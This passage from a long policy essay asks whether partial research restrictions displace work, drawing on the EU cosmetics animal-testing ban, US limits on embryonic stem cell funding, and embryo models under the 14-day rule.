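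The ban also left a gap because it covers only tests done to satisfy the cosmetics law. REACH can still require animal tests on the same ingredients, because factory workers may handle them in greater quantities and at higher concentrations than consumers do, as the EU's chemicals agency (ECHA) explains in *Cosmetics REACH interface*. Knight and colleagues found 419 REACH files for substances whose only reported use was cosmetics, and 63 of them (15 percent) included animal tests completed after the ban. In 2023 the chemicals company Symrise lost a court case against ECHA's demand for tests on two sunscreen ingredients. Campaigners said the tests would involve more than 5,500 animals, according to CosmeticsDesign-Europe's *Toothless ban on animal testing for cosmetics virtually meaningless* (2023).

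Those 63 files are not evidence of displacement, because REACH would have required the data even without the cosmetics ban. The ban failed to prevent the tests but did not cause them. The gap is hard to see in official statistics because the EU records these tests under industrial chemicals.

Overall, animal use has fallen. According to the European Commission's *Summary report on statistical information on the use of animals* (2026), laboratories in the EU and Norway used 7.97 million animals for the first time in 2023, down 9.6 percent from 2018. Uses to meet regulatory requirements fell by 35.1 percent, to 1.05 million. The changes varied greatly between types of test:

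| Type of test | Uses in 2018 | Uses in 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch potency (strength of each batch of a product, such as a vaccine) | 752,958 | 454,749 | −39.6% |
| Pyrogenicity (contaminants that cause fever) | 29,815 | 17,770 | −40.4% |
| Skin irritation or corrosion | 3,998 | 2,816 | −29.6% |
| Eye irritation or corrosion | 840 | 334 | −60.2% |
| Reproductive toxicity | 58,562 | 84,259 | +43.9% |
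| Developmental toxicity | 63,271 | 89,010 | +40.7% |

This pattern fits the steering view well. Animal use fell where regulators had accepted alternatives and rose for effects that are harder to test without animals. Testing under industrial chemicals law rose by 41 percent. The Commission thinks this may be due to a campaign to find and correct incomplete REACH files.

The cosmetics ban can explain little of the fall since 2018. Batch potency tests account for more than half of the drop in regulatory uses, while skin and eye irritation tests were already rare. Any large effect of the 2009 and 2013 deadlines would have come too early to appear in these figures.

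The use of fish rose by 11.9 percent while the use of mammals fell by 19.4 percent. Researchers replacing mice with fish is unlikely to be the main reason, because the two animals dominate different kinds of research. Mice make up 81 percent of uses in research centred on humans, while fish make up 82 percent in research centred on animals, such as studies of animal nutrition and disease.

None of these figures has a comparison group, so the fall may have other causes. In Great Britain, scientists completed 2.68 million procedures in 2023, and animal research was at its lowest level since 2001. The Royal Society of Biology's *2023 national statistics on the use of animal in science released* mentions changes in research priorities and funding, as well as alternatives to animal use, as possible reasons.

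An accepted alternative does not always displace the old method. Non-animal pyrogenicity tests are available for most uses, and Austria last reported using animals for pyrogenicity testing in 2018. But Spain's use of animals in these tests rose by 13.5 percent between 2022 and 2023. Ireland's also rose, because laboratories were using rabbits to validate the replacement. The campaign coalition ECEAE complains that laboratories and regulators still do not consistently use validated methods.

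The US has relied more on encouragement than on bans. In 2025 the FDA published a roadmap for reducing animal tests in drug development. A group of experts thought the roadmap had made an impact within a year but foresaw problems in scaling up and harmonising rules internationally, according to RAPS's *Experts say FDA's plan to reduce animal testing is already seeing success*. In September 2026 the FDA (2026) replaced "animal tests" in its regulations with "nonclinical tests", to make clear that drug developers may use other methods. The new rule does not ban animal studies or change the standard of evidence. The agency also published 25 examples of non-animal methods in use. The examples show that these methods can serve particular purposes, but not that they can replace animals generally.

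On the same day, the National Institutes of Health announced $88 million for ten construction projects to advance new methods. The NIH (2026) also asked the institutions it funds whether they could report each year how many animals they use.

Without such a count, nobody can say whether American animal use has fallen. Rise for Animals' *NIH Is Investing in NAMs, But Will Animals Be Spared?* (2026) explains that institutions report an average daily inventory roughly every four years, and may base it on the number of cages. The campaign group also describes a Stanford experiment in which researchers implanted human brain organoids, small lab-grown clusters of brain cells, into mice engineered to lack most of their cortex. Organoids, which many people hope will replace animals, gave these researchers a new reason to use mice.

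### Where the views part

Four questions divide people who think uneven rules backfire from those who rely on deterrence and those who want to steer.

| Question | Uneven rules backfire | Partial rules deter | Rules should steer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much work moves (d)? | Most of it, and more as the substitute improves | Much less than the rule stops, and only slowly | As much as possible, if the substitute is safer |
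| Does the substitute carry the original problem (q)? | Often, and it may be worse | It matters less if little work moves | This decides whether moving work does good |
| Does scarcity speed the substitute up? | Yes, because inventors follow demand | Often not, because skills and money are short | Sometimes, but direct funding may do it better |
| Would broader rules do better? | Yes, if they cover every route to the same harm | Only if governments can pass and enforce them | Not if they also block the safer route |

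The value of d differs between types of animal test. Skin irritation tests had a workable substitute, while reproductive toxicity tests still lack a full one, so a single value for all animal testing would hide the most useful information.

The question about scarcity is the hardest to settle because governments often restrict a method and fund its replacement at the same time. If scarcity drives invention, progress on the substitute should speed up after a restriction even where its funding hasn't changed. If funding drives invention, progress should rise and fall with funding, including in countries that never restricted the original method.

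## Does restricted work stop, move or change method? US limits on embryonic stem cell funding

In 2001 the US limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells. Scientists could give up the work, find other funding, join colleagues abroad or look for a method that needed no embryos. Several teams have since measured how scientists responded, which makes this an unusually well-documented case of displaced research.

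### What the policy restricted

Human embryonic stem cells come from embryos a few days old and can develop into any type of cell in the body. Researchers keep them as "lines", populations that keep dividing in the laboratory. Starting, or "deriving", a new line normally destroys an embryo, but experimenting on an existing line does not. Congress has barred federal money for research that destroys embryos since 1996, but a government lawyer under President Clinton concluded that the ban did not cover research on cells already taken from an embryo. The NIH invited grant applications in 2000, but cancelled the first review meeting days before it was due to take place in April 2001, while the new Bush administration reconsidered the policy (Levine, 2006, *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research*).

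On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush announced that federal money could support research only on existing embryonic stem cell lines. States, companies and charities could still pay for work on newer ones. The policy was less restrictive than its reputation suggests, and it gave the field its first federal grants. But the eligible lines disappointed scientists. Bush had spoken of more than 60, yet five years later only 21 qualified, and scientists had grown all of them on mouse cells, which made medical use harder. Laboratories that used federal money for old lines and private money for new ones also had to keep the two kinds of work physically separate.

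President Obama repealed the policy on 9 March 2009, but the uncertainty continued. A federal judge blocked funding for the research in August 2010, and an appeals court overturned that order only in April 2011, according to Owen-Smith, Scott and McCormick in *Expand and Regularize Federal Funding for Human Pluripotent Stem Cell Research*.

### A sharp fall and a partial recovery

Furman and colleagues estimated the 35 to 40 percent shortfall by comparing American and foreign papers that cited 16 early papers on human embryonic stem cells. They made the same comparison for RNA interference, to allow for any general drift of research away from the US. Relative to foreign output, American output was down 51 percent in 2001, 59 percent in 2002 and 2003, and 29 percent from 2004 to 2007. By 2007, the last year they studied, the gap was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

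Researchers at the 25 top-ranked American universities recovered almost completely after 2003, while those at other institutions recovered only in part. Rich universities could find other money. Harvard opened a stem cell institute in 2004, and donors had given it about $50 million by 2006. International collaboration also helped. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues dipped only in 2001. State money came too late to start the recovery, since New Jersey awarded the first state grants in December 2005.

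The August announcement can't explain all of the early decline. Projects in this field take roughly six months to a year to reach publication, so many papers due in 2001 depended on decisions scientists made before they knew the policy. Furman and colleagues think uncertainty after the 2000 election may have discouraged researchers, but their data cannot separate that effect from the policy's.

Comparing American with foreign research also exaggerates the American loss if some of the work moved abroad. Suppose American and foreign laboratories would each have produced 100 papers without the policy. With it, the US loses 30 papers, 10 of which are produced abroad instead. The US then produces 70 papers and other countries 110, so American output is 36 percent below foreign output, although it fell by only 30 percent.

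### Why another study found no overall loss

*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) concluded that the policy had no significant effect on the total amount of American research. It counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells published up to 2010 and compared each country's share of them with its share in two fields that the policy did not restrict.

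| Authors' location | Human embryonic stem cells, 1999–2010 | Other stem cells, 1999–2010 | RNA interference, 1998–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Countries with flexible rules | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Countries with constraining rules | 11% | 28% | 25% |

The US did at least as well in embryonic stem cells as in the other two fields. However, scientists published only 42 of the 1,847 papers, about 2 percent, in the first five years after the field began in late 1998, and Furman and colleagues found the steepest losses within those years. Even if the US had produced none of those 42 papers, its share for the whole period would hardly have changed. The count also runs three years past the end of the other study, into a period when state grants funded research and Obama had repealed the policy.

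The studies also measured different outcomes. Furman and colleagues counted papers that built on a few early discoveries, while Vakili and colleagues counted all papers on the subject, whatever they cited. An American scientist who moved to a newer question in the field and stopped citing the early papers would look like a loss in the first study but not in the second. Vakili and colleagues also compared shares over the whole period rather than changes from before the policy to after it.

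The choice of comparison field probably matters less, because both teams used RNA interference. Vakili and colleagues also used other stem cell research, which displaced scientists might have joined. Any such move would have made embryonic research look worse by comparison, so it can't explain why they found no loss.

Counts by subject also disagree. *An international gap in human ES cell research* (2006) reported that the US was falling behind. Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell*, used the same search terms over a longer period and found that the American share rose from 22 percent in 1998–2001 to 30 percent in 2002–2005. Löser, Kobold and colleagues (2012), in *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells*, also found a consistently high American contribution. So few papers predate the policy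 that small differences in which ones a search catches could reverse the trend.

More usefully, Moon and Cho separated the derivation of new cell lines from later work. The American share of derivation papers fell from 25 percent in 1998–2001 to 13.9 percent in 2002–2005, while the American share of papers on how the cells specialise rose from 25 to 31.6 percent. The numbers are small, and the derivation figures could come from as few as 2 papers out of 8 and 5 out of 36. But the policy was strictest on derivation, the step that destroys embryos, because no new line could qualify for federal money. A count of the whole field can therefore show no loss even if the policy reduced the work its supporters objected to.

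### Other funders and other countries

Much of the work moved to states that paid for it. In November 2004 Californian voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research, and several other states set up smaller programmes. By 2007 the states were providing $250 million a year for embryonic stem cell research, nearly three times what the NIH spent on it in the 2008 financial year. Vakili and colleagues found that output followed similar trends in funding and non-funding states until about 2007. After that, output rose quickly in the states that had started funding early and declined in those that never did.

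The effect on California outlasted the repeal. In 2012 and 2013, 42 percent of American papers related to human embryonic stem cells had a Californian author, compared with 18 percent of American cancer papers, according to Georgia Tech. More than half of those Californian papers acknowledged state funding.

It is less clear how many scientists moved. Levine surveyed American researchers in late 2005 and early 2006, and 34 percent of the heads of stem cell laboratories said they were likely to leave their institution within three to four years, compared with 21 percent in less contentious fields. Stem cell scientists in states with restrictive laws were more inclined to leave, even after Levine adjusted for age, tenure and other differences. But the survey measured intentions, not actual moves, and only 15 percent of the laboratory heads chose state funding as the most important factor in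 a move, while more than twice as many chose the strength of the network of collaborators. Most of California's gain may have come from scientists who already worked there or who started their careers there.

American scientists also worked more with colleagues in countries with flexible rules. Almost 30 percent of American papers on embryonic stem cells had a foreign co-author. American scientists in this field partnered with colleagues in flexible countries 3.9 times as often as with those in constrained ones, while the ratio in the comparison fields was 1.5. A few went beyond collaboration, including one scientist surveyed in *Democracy Derived?* (Scott, McCormick and colleagues, 2011) who had moved to Belgium to derive new lines, a project that produced 15.

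Some of the growth abroad came from people who had never worked in the US. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews by the researcher Dominique McMahon in China, India and Brazil, where several people said the field was strategic to enter because countries such as the US were reluctant to pursue it. Moon and Cho found that China, South Korea and the UK all increased their share of derivation papers after 2001. These countries' output might have grown anyway, but the interviews suggest that US policy was part of the reason.

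The countries with constraining rules, including Germany, Italy and France, did much worse than the US. Their share of embryonic stem cell papers was less than half their share of other stem cell research. These countries typically made the work illegal, whereas the US only withheld one source of funding. The weaker output fits the view that bans deter research, but scientists in those countries may also have been less interested in the work, since the attitudes that lead a country to ban research can also put scientists off it.

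American scientists probably did not switch on a large scale to stem cells from adults or animals, which the policy left alone. Furman and colleagues considered this switch so natural that they rejected those fields as their main comparison. But the American share of papers building on that work did not rise, and it began to fall in 2003.

### Companies

Under the policy, companies could still use their own money, but American companies seem to have pulled back. *Public Research, Technology Licensing, and IP Commercialization* (Huang and Jong, 2014) counts new cell therapies entering laboratory or clinical trials. The number from American companies fell from 26 in 2002 to 10 in 2005, while the number from foreign companies rose from 5 to 24. American companies led again by 2006.

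Jong's explanation, in Leiden University's *How public money for science leads to new medicines* (2019), is that companies prefer fields where public funding looks secure. Public money also supports the investors, equipment makers and trial partners that a new therapy needs. If so, withdrawing public money discourages private work instead of making room for it.

However, the figures cover every kind of cell therapy. In 43 percent of the projects that Huang and Jong analysed, the cells came from the patient being treated, so they were not embryonic. If the policy caused the whole fall, it must have deterred a lot of work outside its scope. American companies also started far more projects than foreign ones in 2002, the year after the announcement, and reached their low point three years later. A delay is plausible because therapies take years to prepare, but other causes could also have contributed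 to the fall.

Huang and Jong also found that 92 percent of the American projects begun between 2001 and 2003 failed, compared with 85 percent of foreign ones. The foreign group had only 27 projects, so two more failures there would have closed the gap. The later version of the study, *Public Funding for Science and the Value of Corporate R&D Projects* (Huang and Jong, 2019), again reports fewer starts and more abandoned projects in the US, followed by a reversal. The timing of that reversal is uncertain. According to Leiden University's account, numbers rose quickly after the 2009 repeal, but the 2014 figures show American companies leading again three years before it, which makes state money a more likely explanation than the repeal.

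### Did the limits produce a new method?

In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's group in Japan made the first induced pluripotent stem cells by reprogramming ordinary mouse cells to behave like embryonic ones. The review *iPSCs* explains that earlier studies of which genes were active in embryonic stem cells had supplied a list of candidates. The group used viruses to carry candidate genes into fibroblasts, a common connective tissue cell, and found that four genes (Oct4, Sox2, Klf4 and c-Myc) were enough to reprogram the cells. In 2007 two groups, one of them Yamanaka's, made induced pluripotent stem cells from human cells.

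Yamanaka wanted such cells for two reasons. They would avoid the use of embryos, which many people objected to, and they could be made from the patient's own cells. A patient's immune system may reject tissue grown from someone else's cells, so researchers would have had a reason to look for this method even if no government had restricted embryo research. According to *Pluripotent stem cell derived hepatocytes*, the group was also inspired by earlier successes in nuclear transfer, the cloning technique in which an egg resets the nucleus of an adult cell.

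Yamanaka's laboratory was in Japan, where American funding rules did not apply. Japan's own rules might have mattered, but analysts disagree about how strict they were. Vakili and colleagues class Japan as constrained, while Moon and Cho class it as permissive. They may differ because Vakili and colleagues' category includes countries where cultural norms held the research back. Japan produced 4 percent of papers on human embryonic stem cells but 9 percent of those on other stem cells, so something probably discouraged its scientists from working on the embryonic cells. But Yamanaka first succeeded with mouse cells, which the limits on human embryos did not cover.

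The limits may have done more to spread the use of induced pluripotent cells than to bring about their discovery. Aalto-Setälä, Conklin and Lo noted in *Obtaining Consent for Future Research with Induced Pluripotent Cells* (2009) that these cells faced no federal funding restrictions. The President's Council on Bioethics had called them "ethically unproblematic". Scientists adopted them much faster than they had adopted embryonic stem cells. Owen-Smith and colleagues suggest that a wish to escape restrictions may have contributed, but the new cells were also easy to make, and researchers already knew how to grow embryonic ones. If the limits had the kind of benefit that Loike and Fischbach claim, it more plausibly lay in this faster spread than in the discovery itself.

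### A substitute that needed the original

Opponents of embryo research hailed the discovery as proof that such research was unnecessary and should end. Scientists replied that they would still need embryonic cells for at least several years while they perfected the new technique, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *States Vie For Stem-Cell Scientists* (2008).

To test whether induced cells were replacing embryonic ones, Scott and colleagues examined the cell lines used in published papers. In 2008, only 15 papers used induced cells, and 3 of those also used embryonic ones. In 2010, 161 of 574 papers used induced cells, and 100 of those (62 percent) also used embryonic ones. The other 61, or 11 percent of all 574 papers, used induced cells alone.

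The restrictions had not kept most users of the new cells out of embryonic stem cell research. Among senior authors who published work with induced cells in 2008 and 2009, 55 used both induced and embryonic cells, and only 14 used induced cells alone. Many of these senior authors were established embryonic stem cell researchers at places such as Harvard and the University of Wisconsin. They often checked the new cells against embryonic lines such as H9, an early Wisconsin line that one scientist called "the standard."

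American funding rules only partly explain this reliance on old lines. *Power-Laws and the Use of Pluripotent Stem Cell Lines* reports that researchers in other countries also favoured a few early lines. Scott and colleagues conclude that the two types of cell are complementary, and that cutting funding for embryonic stem cell research would damage research on the alternative.

Scott and colleagues were writing only three years after the first human induced cells. Scientists usually test a new tool against the old one before trusting it, so heavy use of embryonic and induced cells together in 2010 does not mean that they would always need both. Scott and colleagues acknowledge that this could be a vetting period. Two of them also joined Owen-Smith in arguing for more federal funding.

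The substitute's early dependence on embryonic stem cell research is better established. That research supplied the candidate genes, the methods for growing induced pluripotent stem cells and the standard for judging them. A worldwide ban on all embryonic stem cell research, including research on mice, would probably have delayed the substitute. A ban on human work alone might have left the 2006 mouse experiment unaffected but made the human version harder to develop and check. A strict rule can therefore delay a substitute that would make the rule easier to live with, while a partial rule lets enough of the restricted work continue to support the substitute's development.

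### How much work was displaced

The displacement rate, d, changed over time. American output fell by more than half relative to foreign output in 2002 and 2003, which would not have happened if other funders had immediately replaced the missing federal money, so d was well below 1 for American research as a whole in those years. It rose as donors, states and foreign partners stepped in, and by 2007 it may have been close to 1 at the richest universities. Evaluators who stopped in 2003 would have concluded that the policy deterred research, while those who began in 2007 could easily have missed the effect.

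The harm of the displaced work depends on what the policy was for. People who object to destroying embryos consider it just as bad to derive a stem cell line with a donor's money as with federal money, so for them the relative risk, q, is 1. For those who object only to making federal taxpayers pay, q is close to zero and the move to private funders was a success.

The switch to induced cells accounts for little of the displacement in these years. Human induced cells did not exist until 2007, after most of the American recovery, and in 2010 nearly nine out of ten papers in the field still used embryonic cells. Some of the 61 papers that used only induced cells would have appeared even without any restriction.

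Laboratory records and grant applications could show whether the US limits helped cause the invention. If Yamanaka's group was already pursuing reprogramming before August 2001, the limits cannot have prompted the project. If the group started later, its applications might show whether it chose the method because of rules on human embryos, to avoid immune rejection, or because the scientific problem had become solvable.

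The spread of the method is easier to test. If restrictions drove it, laboratories that relied on federal money should have adopted induced cells sooner than similar laboratories with private or state money. Adoption should also have been faster in countries that banned embryonic work, after allowing for the size of their stem cell fields. And growth in American use of induced cells should have slowed after the 2009 repeal, compared with growth in countries whose rules stayed the same.

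Researchers would also have to account for new funding. Georgia Tech reports that Connecticut gave 97 percent of its stem cell grants to embryonic work and California 75 percent, but New Jersey and New York only 21 percent. If the use of induced cells grew fastest where states paid for it, and no faster where embryonic work was restricted, funding would explain the growth better than the restrictions would.

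## Does a substitute escape the reason for the rule? Embryo models and the 14-day limit

People who objected to destroying embryos could accept induced pluripotent stem cells. Embryo models, which scientists can grow from the same cells, are a harder case because they are meant to resemble embryos. If a model resembles one closely enough, the original objection may apply to it too.

### A limit that nobody could reach

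*Human stem cell-based embryo models* (Martinez Arias, Rivron and colleagues, 2026) traces the 14-day rule to the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare, which proposed it in 1979 in response to in vitro fertilisation (IVF). A British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock gave the rule its familiar form in 1984, and Parliament made it UK law in 1990.

Permitted culture ends early if the primitive streak appears before day 14. The streak marks the start of gastrulation, the week in which an embryo's cells separate into layers and form the basic plan of the body. Many people think an individual begins when the streak appears. Warnock also wanted a limit that was easy to enforce. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) gives her explanation: "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records."

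When Parliament passed the law, nobody could keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for 14 days. Two papers in early 2016 first raised the possibility of going past the limit, according to Nuffield Foundation's *Nuffield Council on Bioethics publishes collection of views*. So for about 25 years the rule stopped no experiments and cannot have displaced any, although it may have given laboratories less reason to improve their culture methods. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, the ethicist Anna Smajdor points out that scientists began asking for an extension once longer culture looked feasible, and she wonders whether the limit was ever more than "a pragmatic symbol of what the public would accept".

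Scientists learned to grow human embryos to day 14 and monkey embryos beyond gastrulation only in roughly the past ten years, so any displacement of experiments must date from that period.

### Models without a day zero

Embryo models differ in the stage they imitate and in how much of the embryo they include. A blastoid resembles a blastocyst, the hollow ball of cells that an embryo forms five or six days after fertilisation, before it implants in the womb. A gastruloid imitates parts of development between about day 14 and day 21, but it lacks supporting tissues, such as those that form the placenta, and does not develop into a complete embryo. In more ambitious work, researchers aim to reproduce the whole embryo after implantation. Mouse versions have developed beating hearts and rudimentary brains, though with structural defects. Human versions have not got much past the equivalent of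 day 14, and few get that far.

A limit counted in days does not fit embryo models. They have no day zero to count from, and they can skip stages, develop at an unpredictable pace, or contain only some of the tissues of an embryo of a given age. In *Morally relevant features warranting ethical oversight in human stem cell-based embryo models*, Moris, Martinez Arias and colleagues (2026) conclude that a time limit alone cannot regulate them.

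### How far did the limit drive the models?

The timing of human embryo models suggests that the 14-day limit could have prompted them. *Stem cell-based embryo models* (Clark, Cook-Andersen and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2021 there were only a few papers on embryo models, mostly from mice, and that several groups have since built complex human ones. But the methods grew out of research on how stem cells organise themselves, which had already produced miniature guts and brains, and that research might have led to embryo models regardless of the law.

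Scientists have given several reasons for using embryo models. One is the 14-day limit. Sawai, Ishida and colleagues (2026) report in *What counts as an embryo?* that the ISSCR has argued models could be an ethically acceptable alternative to growing natural embryos beyond 14 days. Another reason is that natural embryos are scarce. Researchers depend on donations from IVF patients and have almost no access to embryos at the stages around implantation and gastrulation. Laboratories can also make models in large numbers to screen drugs, or grow them from the cells of a patient with a particular disease.

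These statements don't show how many scientists would have chosen models without the limit, but the type of model is some evidence. A blastoid resembles an embryo of five or six days, which a licensed British laboratory may already study, so the time limit cannot be the reason for making one. Scientists probably make blastoids because embryos are scarce and blastoids can be produced in large numbers. The limit is a more plausible reason for making gastruloids and models of the whole embryo after implantation.

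Taiwan's experience also counts against a large effect, because it suggests that a gap in the law is not enough by itself to attract scientists. Taiwanese law defines an embryo as a fertilised egg, so embryo models fall outside the embryo rules. When the Taiwan Science Media Center consulted experts in 2023, there was almost no human embryo model research in Taiwan, though organoid research was thriving. The experts thought ethical concerns and the 14-day rule might continue to hold back work on embryo models.

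Models are also an incomplete substitute. Clark and colleagues expect that scientists will still need human embryos to check whether the models are accurate, much as users of induced stem cells needed embryonic stem cells. The rule forbids that check for the period after day 14, so scientists have to rely on monkey embryos and rare tissue from terminated pregnancies. The limit therefore makes models of later stages more attractive but also harder to check.

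### Does a good enough model inherit the problem?

Even if the limit moved only a little work, people disagree about whether the move did any moral good, and so about q.

One argument is that the more closely a model resembles an embryo, the less it avoids the moral concerns about embryo research. According to BMJ's *When embryo-likeness has moral consequences* (2026), models do avoid those concerns if they do not match embryos in the morally relevant sense, but scientists should not treat an embryo-like entity as "morally lighter" simply because it is a model. Holm (2025), in *Human Stem Cell-Based Embryo Models in Implantation Research*, notes that many models copy only one aspect of development and raise no special concern, but others are meant to become indistinguishable from a fertilised embryo. The bioethicist Gyngell and colleagues go further and see no intrinsic difference that would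 give fertilised embryos a higher status. De Graeff and De Proost (2025) dispute this view in *On the moral (in)equivalence of human embryos and stem cell-derived embryo models*.

UK law gives this side some support. Parliament dropped the requirement of completed fertilisation from the legal definition of an embryo, so it is now hard to argue that the law protects embryos because of how they began.

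People on the other side can reply that an embryo's value need not lie in its biology. Moris and colleagues distinguish intrinsic value from value that depends on something else, such as the embryo's place in a couple's plans for a family or what it symbolises. Models come from donated cells and have no intended parents, and nobody plans to put them in a womb. But the 14-day limit also covers embryos created purely for research, which have no intended parents either.

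A simpler reply is that no existing model could become a baby. Blastoids made from the cells of mice, cows, pigs and monkeys have developed only a little after transfer to an animal. This is a good reason to give current models a low q, but it weakens with every technical improvement.

Much depends on what the limit is for:

| If the limit protects | Then a model |
|---|---|
| Fertilised embryos as such | Escapes the problem, however lifelike it becomes |
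| The potential to become a person | Inherits the problem once it could develop into a fetus |
| The stage at which the body axis forms | May inherit it already, because gastruloids form an axis like the primitive streak |
| Beings that can feel pain | Raises no problem at the equivalent of 14 days, and nor does an embryo |
| Public trust in science | Is as troubling as people find it |

Someone who cares about potential should worry more about a blastoid than a gastruloid, and the reverse is true for someone who cares about the body axis. A gastruloid reaches the protected stage but has no prospect of becoming a fetus. A blastoid stops more than a week short of that stage, but it resembles the last form in which an embryo can still implant and grow.

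The evidence on public trust is mixed. In a series of public discussions in Britain, most participants saw embryo models as different from embryos but still wanted some regulation. Moris and colleagues think that beating heart tissue, fingers or the beginnings of a face could disturb people even if these features have no moral importance in themselves.

Potential is the hardest of these to assess, because the obvious experiment is to put a human model into a womb, which scientists widely consider unethical. One proposed test would require a human model to reproduce development accurately up to the permitted limit, and the same kind of model in several animal species, especially primates, to produce live, fertile offspring. Lewis and Holm (2026), in *Human stem cell-based embryo models and the 2025 ISSCR Guidelines*, object that species differ too much in implantation and early growth for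 animal births to settle what a human model could do.

Researchers could try to lower q by design, for instance by adding a genetic "kill switch" that prevents further development. Moris and colleagues warn that this raises a new question, since the model's capacities would be suppressed rather than absent. Anyone who thinks a blastoid has the status of an embryo is unlikely to object less because scientists have engineered it to die.

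Scale also complicates the comparison. Suppose a project would have used 20 embryos and its replacement uses 2,000 blastoids. For people who count harm per entity, the replacement is better only if a blastoid matters less than one-hundredth as much as an embryo. Models are most useful to scientists because they can be made in large numbers, but this could also raise q well above its value in a one-to-one comparison.

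### Rules for the substitute

The ISSCR's 2021 guidelines tried to sort models by their potential to develop. "Integrated" models contained the cells that form the embryo proper and all the supporting tissues, and needed specialised review. BioNews' *Are human embryo models embryos?* describes these as models that might develop further in the right culture or, in theory, in a uterus. "Non-integrated" models, such as gastruloids, lacked some of those tissues, and scientists usually only had to report them.

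The scheme lasted four years. Scientists found ways to make complex models without all the supporting tissues, and these would have counted as non-integrated under the guidelines even though some still formed a primitive streak or a yolk sac. The American plant-pest rule failed in a similar way, because it depended on an ingredient that developers could leave out. However, Clark and colleagues attribute the change to unexpected scientific progress and do not suggest that anyone left out tissues to avoid review.

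The 2025 revision dropped the distinction. A committee must now review all organised three-dimensional human models, and must review more complex ones in more depth. Researchers must explain why a simpler model would not do and set a time limit tied to the developmental milestones they are studying. The revision also prohibits transferring a human model to any uterus or using an artificial system to bring one to viability.

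BioNews' *Complexity without ethics* criticises the new test, arguing that complexity matters only if it could lead to morally relevant features. On this view, committees that ask about those features are still asking the old question about integration. Moris and colleagues try to make the question more precise by asking committees to consider a model's stage of development, how its organs connect, whether it could reach fetal stages or form working nerve circuits, and what the public is likely to find disturbing. *A two-tier framework for responsible research on human embryo models* (2026) proposes one fixed limit, that no model should ever gain the capacity for sentience. That limit would allow models to develop far beyond the stage at which the law stops work on embryos.

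Lewis and Holm think the 2025 revision greatly reduces the risk that a troubling model will escape review, but they identify four remaining problems:

- Committees normally review one protocol at a time. A laboratory could develop placental tissue and a model of the womb lining in separate exempt projects, and specialised review might begin only late in the programme, when it combines them with embryo-like tissue.
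- The guidelines still exempt three-dimensional models of "specific stages" of development, which leaves the status of some partial models unclear.
- They do not explain how the limits follow from the ISSCR's own ethical principles.
- Committees might give too much weight to animal results.

To address the first problem, Lewis and Holm suggest that researchers should consult the committee as soon as they plan a step that would make a model substantially more embryo-like. They don't report any laboratory splitting its work to delay review. Research is often done in separate parts anyway, so a committee would find it hard to tell whether a laboratory had split its work to delay review.

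National rules differ much more than the guidelines do. Australia treats blastoids as embryos and limits them to 14 days, which removes any legal advantage in switching to them. France allows models that include the supporting tissues to reach the equivalent of 28 days.

Sawai and colleagues compared six Asian jurisdictions. South Korea, like Taiwan, defines an embryo by fertilisation, which appears to leave embryo models outside its embryo law, although other rules on human biological material still apply. Singapore's definition includes development that begins "by other means", but no court has decided whether that covers a model. China and Malaysia have no statutory definition. China issued binding guidelines on models in 2025. Malaysia's guidelines don't mention models and apply mainly to public institutions, so private companies there may face weaker oversight.

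Japan defines an embryo by its capacity to develop into an individual in the womb. In 2026 it extended its stem cell guidelines to embryo models, which it does not currently regard as embryos. An ethics committee must review every project and researchers must notify the government, but projects do not need the government review that embryo research requires. Kamisato and Akutsu, who helped develop the framework, explain in *Balancing flexibility and ethical oversight* (2026) that a working group had wanted a maximum culture period. The expert panel above it decided against one because it thought fetus-like models with working brains were implausible for now. Researchers must instead justify their culture period as the shortest that meets their aims, and they may not transfer a model to a human or animal womb.

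Japan's rules for embryo models are lighter than its rules for embryos but stricter than before, when models made from widely available induced stem cell lines had no formal oversight. The rules still give researchers a reason to use models instead of embryos, and they let the government see who is using them.

### Would a 30-day limit bring scientists back to embryos?

On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, recommended raising the limit for embryos to 30 days. The UK's fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), had recommended 28 days in 2024, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. The Council chose 30 to give researchers more scope to study early organs and the closure of the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord. For each project that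 goes beyond 14 days, researchers would have to justify a specific limit, which the HFEA would enforce as a condition of the licence.

The Council drew on a public dialogue that included a citizens' summit of about 100 people. Most participants wanted a fixed legal limit but disagreed about where to set it, according to Sciencewise's *14-Day Rule for Human Embryo Research public dialogue* (2025). Smajdor considers the promised medical benefits speculative and notes that the scientists making the promises have the most to gain.

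If Parliament agrees to a longer limit, some work on days 14 to 30 would probably move from models to embryos, since real embryos provide better evidence about how embryos develop. But a longer limit would not increase the number of donated embryos. Many embryos would die before reaching the new stages, and scientists often could not tell whether a defect came from the embryo or from the laboratory conditions. Nobody could use donated embryos to screen thousands of drugs. An earlier Nuffield report also suggested letting models develop to the equivalent of 56 days, so models would still reach stages that embryos could not.

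Loosening the limit could even increase the use of models. Scientists would then have human embryos of the right age to compare them with, and a model that closely matched the embryos would be worth using more widely. In that case embryos and models would be complements at these stages, and a stricter limit on embryos would reduce the use of both.

If Britain relaxed the 14-day rule, analysts could test how the rule had affected the use of embryo models. They could count British papers that use models of days 14 to 30 before and after the change, and compare the trend with countries that kept the old limit. A relative slowdown in Britain would suggest that the rule had been pushing scientists towards models, while faster growth would suggest that it had been making the models less useful. Blastoid papers would provide a further check, because blastoids model a stage that the rule always allowed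 scientists to study in real embryos.

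## Do human-subjects rules send research to companies, synthetic data and simulated people?

Rules for research on people depend on what counts as research and who counts as a human subject, much as embryo rules depend on what the law counts as an embryo. In the US, they also depend on who is paying. Company experiments, paid data labelling, synthetic patient records and simulated survey respondents can fall outside the American rule.

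### What the Common Rule covers

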